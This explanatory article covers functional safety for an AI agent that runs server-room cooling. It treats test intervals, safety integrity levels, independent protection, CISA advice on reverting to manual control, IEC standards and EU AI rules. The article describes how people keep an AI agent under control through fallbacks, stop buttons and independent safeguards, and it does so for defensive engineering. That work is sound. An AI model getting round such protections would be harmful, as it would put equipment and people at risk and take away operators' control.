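If a safeguard fails unnoticed at a rate of 0.02 per year and is tested every quarter, the average probability that it is broken when needed is 0.02 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.0025. If nobody tests it for ten years, the probability that it is broken by the end is 18%.

Testing more often does not always help, because the safeguard may be out of service during the test. The right-hand column includes four hours of lost protection per test.

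| Test interval | Chance of failure on demand | With four hours out of service per test |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.01 | 0.0105 |
| Quarterly | 0.0025 | 0.0043 |
| Monthly | 0.0008 | 0.0063 |
| Weekly | 0.0002 | 0.024 |

Weekly tests would leave the room less protected than yearly ones. The simplest remedy is to let the thermostat run the room instead of the agent during the test, since an emergency is then much less likely.

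The test must also exercise the whole chain. Warming the thermometer and waiting for every chiller to start does this, while pressing a "test" button on the relay does not. If a yearly test finds only 90% of the possible failures, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the equipment after ten years, the average rises to

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.019

which is nearly double. The watchdog's start-up self-test is a partial test of this kind, because it doesn't show that the chillers will run.

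### Safety integrity levels

Functional-safety engineers grade such figures by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1, the least dependable, to 4.

| Level | Chance of failure on demand, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

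The separate thermometer is on the border between levels 1 and 2 when tested yearly, and quarterly tests put it well within level 2.

The hazard determines which level a company needs. Suppose the room would reach 32 °C once a year without the thermometer, and the company will accept this once in 200 years. The thermometer may then fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005, which requires level 2. If the agent stays in control during the tests, quarterly testing is the only interval in the table that meets this target.

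"Rare" in the standard means no more than one demand a year. If the agent pushes the room to 28 °C every week, the right-hand column applies. One failure in 50 years is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is level 1. More frequent testing doesn't change that, because the safeguard is needed every week and a quarterly test would usually find a fault too late. An agent that relies on the safeguard this often would let the servers overheat about once in 50 years instead of once in 200 or more.

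A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function and the hazard it protects against. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 2 thermometer" can mean only that the thermometer is suitable for use in a SIL 2 function.

The failure probability does not cover design errors either, because the formula describes only parts that worked at first and later broke. If the engineer set the thermometer to act at 38 °C instead of 28 °C, the safeguard fails on every demand, even though every part works and the calculation still gives 0.0025. A test that warms the thermometer until the chillers start would also miss the error, unless somebody recorded the temperature at which they started. Functional-safety standards address design errors through rules for specification, review and testing, which make such errors less common but do not provide a probability for them.

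### Advice from nine agencies

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is the most direct official statement on AI agents in industrial control. It is voluntary and creates no legal duty. Its advice on fallbacks covers four points:

- **Reversion.** Every process that uses AI should have a mechanism for returning it to conventional automation or manual control.
- **Thresholds.** Operators should decide in advance when to go back to a system without AI, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a limit for performance or safety.
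- **Human involvement.** Operators should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.
- **New failure states.** Safety and emergency procedures should cover the ways in which the AI can fail and explain how to bypass or replace it.

The thermostat satisfies the first point in the server room, but manual control also requires someone who can still do the job. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose manual skills. A company could have operators practice during the quarterly test by running the chillers by hand for an hour while the agent is already disengaged.

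The agencies give no numbers for the thresholds. The server room's takeover temperature of 28.25 °C is a safety threshold. A performance threshold might return control to the thermostat if the agent used more energy over a month than the thermostat would have. This condition is useful because an agent that saves no energy adds risk without a benefit, though few engineers would think of it as a reason for fallback.

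The agencies say "limit" rather than "forbid", so their advice does not rule out closed-loop agents such as those at the Fadhili gas plant. They urge caution with these agents because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They are blunter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Under that advice, a language-model agent could choose setpoints with independent protection in place, but should not decide whether to shut down a reactor.

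When buying AI, operators should ask suppliers whether the product can work without constant internet access, and should keep the ability to switch off its AI features. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines, so that an investigator can tell which of them changed a setpoint.

### Independence between control and protection

IEC 61508, the general standard, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, are not laws, but they gain legal force indirectly, for example when a contract requires them or when a regulator expects good engineering practice and accepts compliance with them as proof. A server room may fall outside both standards because overheating mainly damages property, but their reasoning still applies to it.

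Under these standards, an agent that chooses setpoints counts as part of the control system. The second edition of IEC 61508 lets the company either build the whole control system to the standard's safety requirements, which would be extremely hard with a language model inside, or treat it as ordinary equipment and keep the protection separate and independent from it. In the second case, the company must also work out how the control system could fail dangerously. It may not claim that such failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, even if the agent has a spotless record.

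IEC 61511 requires enough separation that a fault in the control system can't compromise the protection. A company can still use one valve for both control and shutdown if an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable, but a valve that sticks open would then both cause the emergency and prevent the shutdown.

Credit for safeguards inside an ordinary control system is also limited. The company may assume they reduce risk by a factor of ten at most, and may count only one such layer if the control system caused the problem. The heartbeat timer, the takeover temperature and the thermostat all run in the server room's PLC, so the company may count a factor of ten for all three together rather than ten for each. If the hazard calls for a factor of 200, the separate thermometer must reduce risk by the remaining factor of 20. It may then fail on one demand in 20, which falls within level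 1, and yearly tests are enough. This holds only if the thermometer has its own wiring and relay and doesn't pass its signal through the PLC.

In these standards, independence also applies to people. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft that national committees voted on, adds minimum levels of independence for those who verify, validate and audit a safety system. The engineer who wrote the PLC's fallback program is a poor choice to test it, because they will probably repeat in the test any misunderstanding they had when writing the program.

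### Where AI fits into the standards

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, long before anyone connected a language model to an industrial plant. Voting on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but that part was still in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

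The revision clarifies how the standard applies to AI by sorting software into technology classes. Broadly, engineers can justify class I software with existing methods, class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows an adequate set of methods for class III. A draft from BSI, the British standards body, covers class I, and also class II when combined with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. A large language model would probably belong to class III today, because no accepted method shows how often it will give a dangerous answer.

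TS 22440 grew out of an earlier report, TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as the report is titled, describes risks and methods for three situations:

1. AI works inside a safety function.
2. A safety function without AI protects equipment that AI controls.
3. Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The server room is an example of the second. A technical report of this kind only gives information, so there is nothing in it to comply with. TS 22440 covers the same three situations but sets requirements. On its page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN describes the document as a companion to existing functional-safety standards, not a replacement for them. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period ended in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, so engineers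 may have to wait for a worked example of an approved design.

### What EU law will require

Most of the binding rules have yet to take effect. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

| Date | What starts to apply |
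|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent duties for machinery, which the European Commission has to write into the Machinery Regulation |

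The Machinery Regulation governs machines that manufacturers sell or put into service in the EU. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, lists several duties that bear on agents. A connection to another device, including a link to a remote agent, must not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. For machines whose behaviour evolves by itself, they must log safety-related decisions and make sure that people can still intervene.

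Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The law firm Baker McKenzie counts six categories that must be assessed by an outside body, including safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. A model that stays fixed after installation may not fit that description.

Under the omnibus, the AI Act's high-risk duties also no longer apply directly to machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French workplace safety organisation, the aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, and the result depends on what the Commission writes. An opinion article, Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, objects that the change temporarily leaves AI safety components in machinery without equivalent AI-specific duties. The objection has some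 force, although the AI Act's duties for such products would not have applied until August 2027 anyway. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements take effect in January 2027, whether or not a machine contains AI.

Two of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern fallbacks. People overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. The system must also be robust, which a provider can achieve with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. In the server room, the button should stop the agent and leave the cooling running.

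Whether such an agent is high-risk depends largely on the term "safety component". The European Union now defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Software intended only to optimise performance fulfils no safety function. In regulated products, the product must also belong to a type that requires outside assessment. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a Northern Irish paper that includes a UK government memorandum, concludes that few machines currently meet both conditions. Annex III separately covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the operator of a large data centre should check that list too.

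A cooling agent is meant to save energy, which suggests that it is not a safety component. But if nothing else protected the servers, its failure could endanger property, and the second half of the definition might apply. With an independent fallback, the company can argue that the agent's failure alone endangers nothing, though courts have not yet tested that argument.

High-risk systems on the market before the AI Act's deadlines have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If an agent's provider replaces the language model every few months, the company will have to decide which replacements count as significant changes.

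### Should AI be inside the safety function?

The argument for allowing AI in safety functions is that it can recognise hazards that simple sensors can't. No thermometer or pressure switch can tell a person from a pallet, for example. EUROGIP mentions collision-prevention devices and vision systems that detect people. Without them, a factory has to keep robots behind fences or light beams, and some jobs, such as driving among pedestrians, are impossible. AI may also detect a developing fault before a reading crosses a fixed limit. Even an imperfect detector can prevent injuries if the realistic alternative is no protection.

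The main objection to using a neural network for a safety function is that its reliability is hard to prove. A camera system that detects 99.9% of approaching people misses one in 1,000. If people approach the robot 50 times a day, it misses someone every 20 days on average. The limit for level 2 is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of constant use. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, a company needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years on one machine, or nearly three and a half years on 100. A conventional safety device has to meet the same target, but engineers can support the claim with known failure rates for its parts and a complete analysis of its logic. They can't analyze a neural network's logic this way, and retraining the network may invalidate the hours already collected.

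If the AI that protects a plant resembles the agent that runs it, the two can also share errors, so the protection is most likely to fail when the agent does.

One compromise is to let AI trigger a shutdown but never prevent or delay one. Suppose a conventional trip fails on 1% of demands and an AI detector misses 20% of the same hazards. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.2% of demands. If the AI detects nothing, the failure rate is still 1%, and the company should claim only that figure in its safety calculation. Adding the AI causes more spurious trips, so the compromise suits only equipment that can stop safely.

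The compromise doesn't work where only AI can detect the hazard, as with a robot that shares its space with people. In that case, the company has to prove that the AI is good enough by itself, or slow the robot enough that it wouldn't seriously injure a person the AI failed to detect. The server room doesn't have this problem because a thermometer measures the hazard directly, and an AI model would be harder to test and no better at the job.
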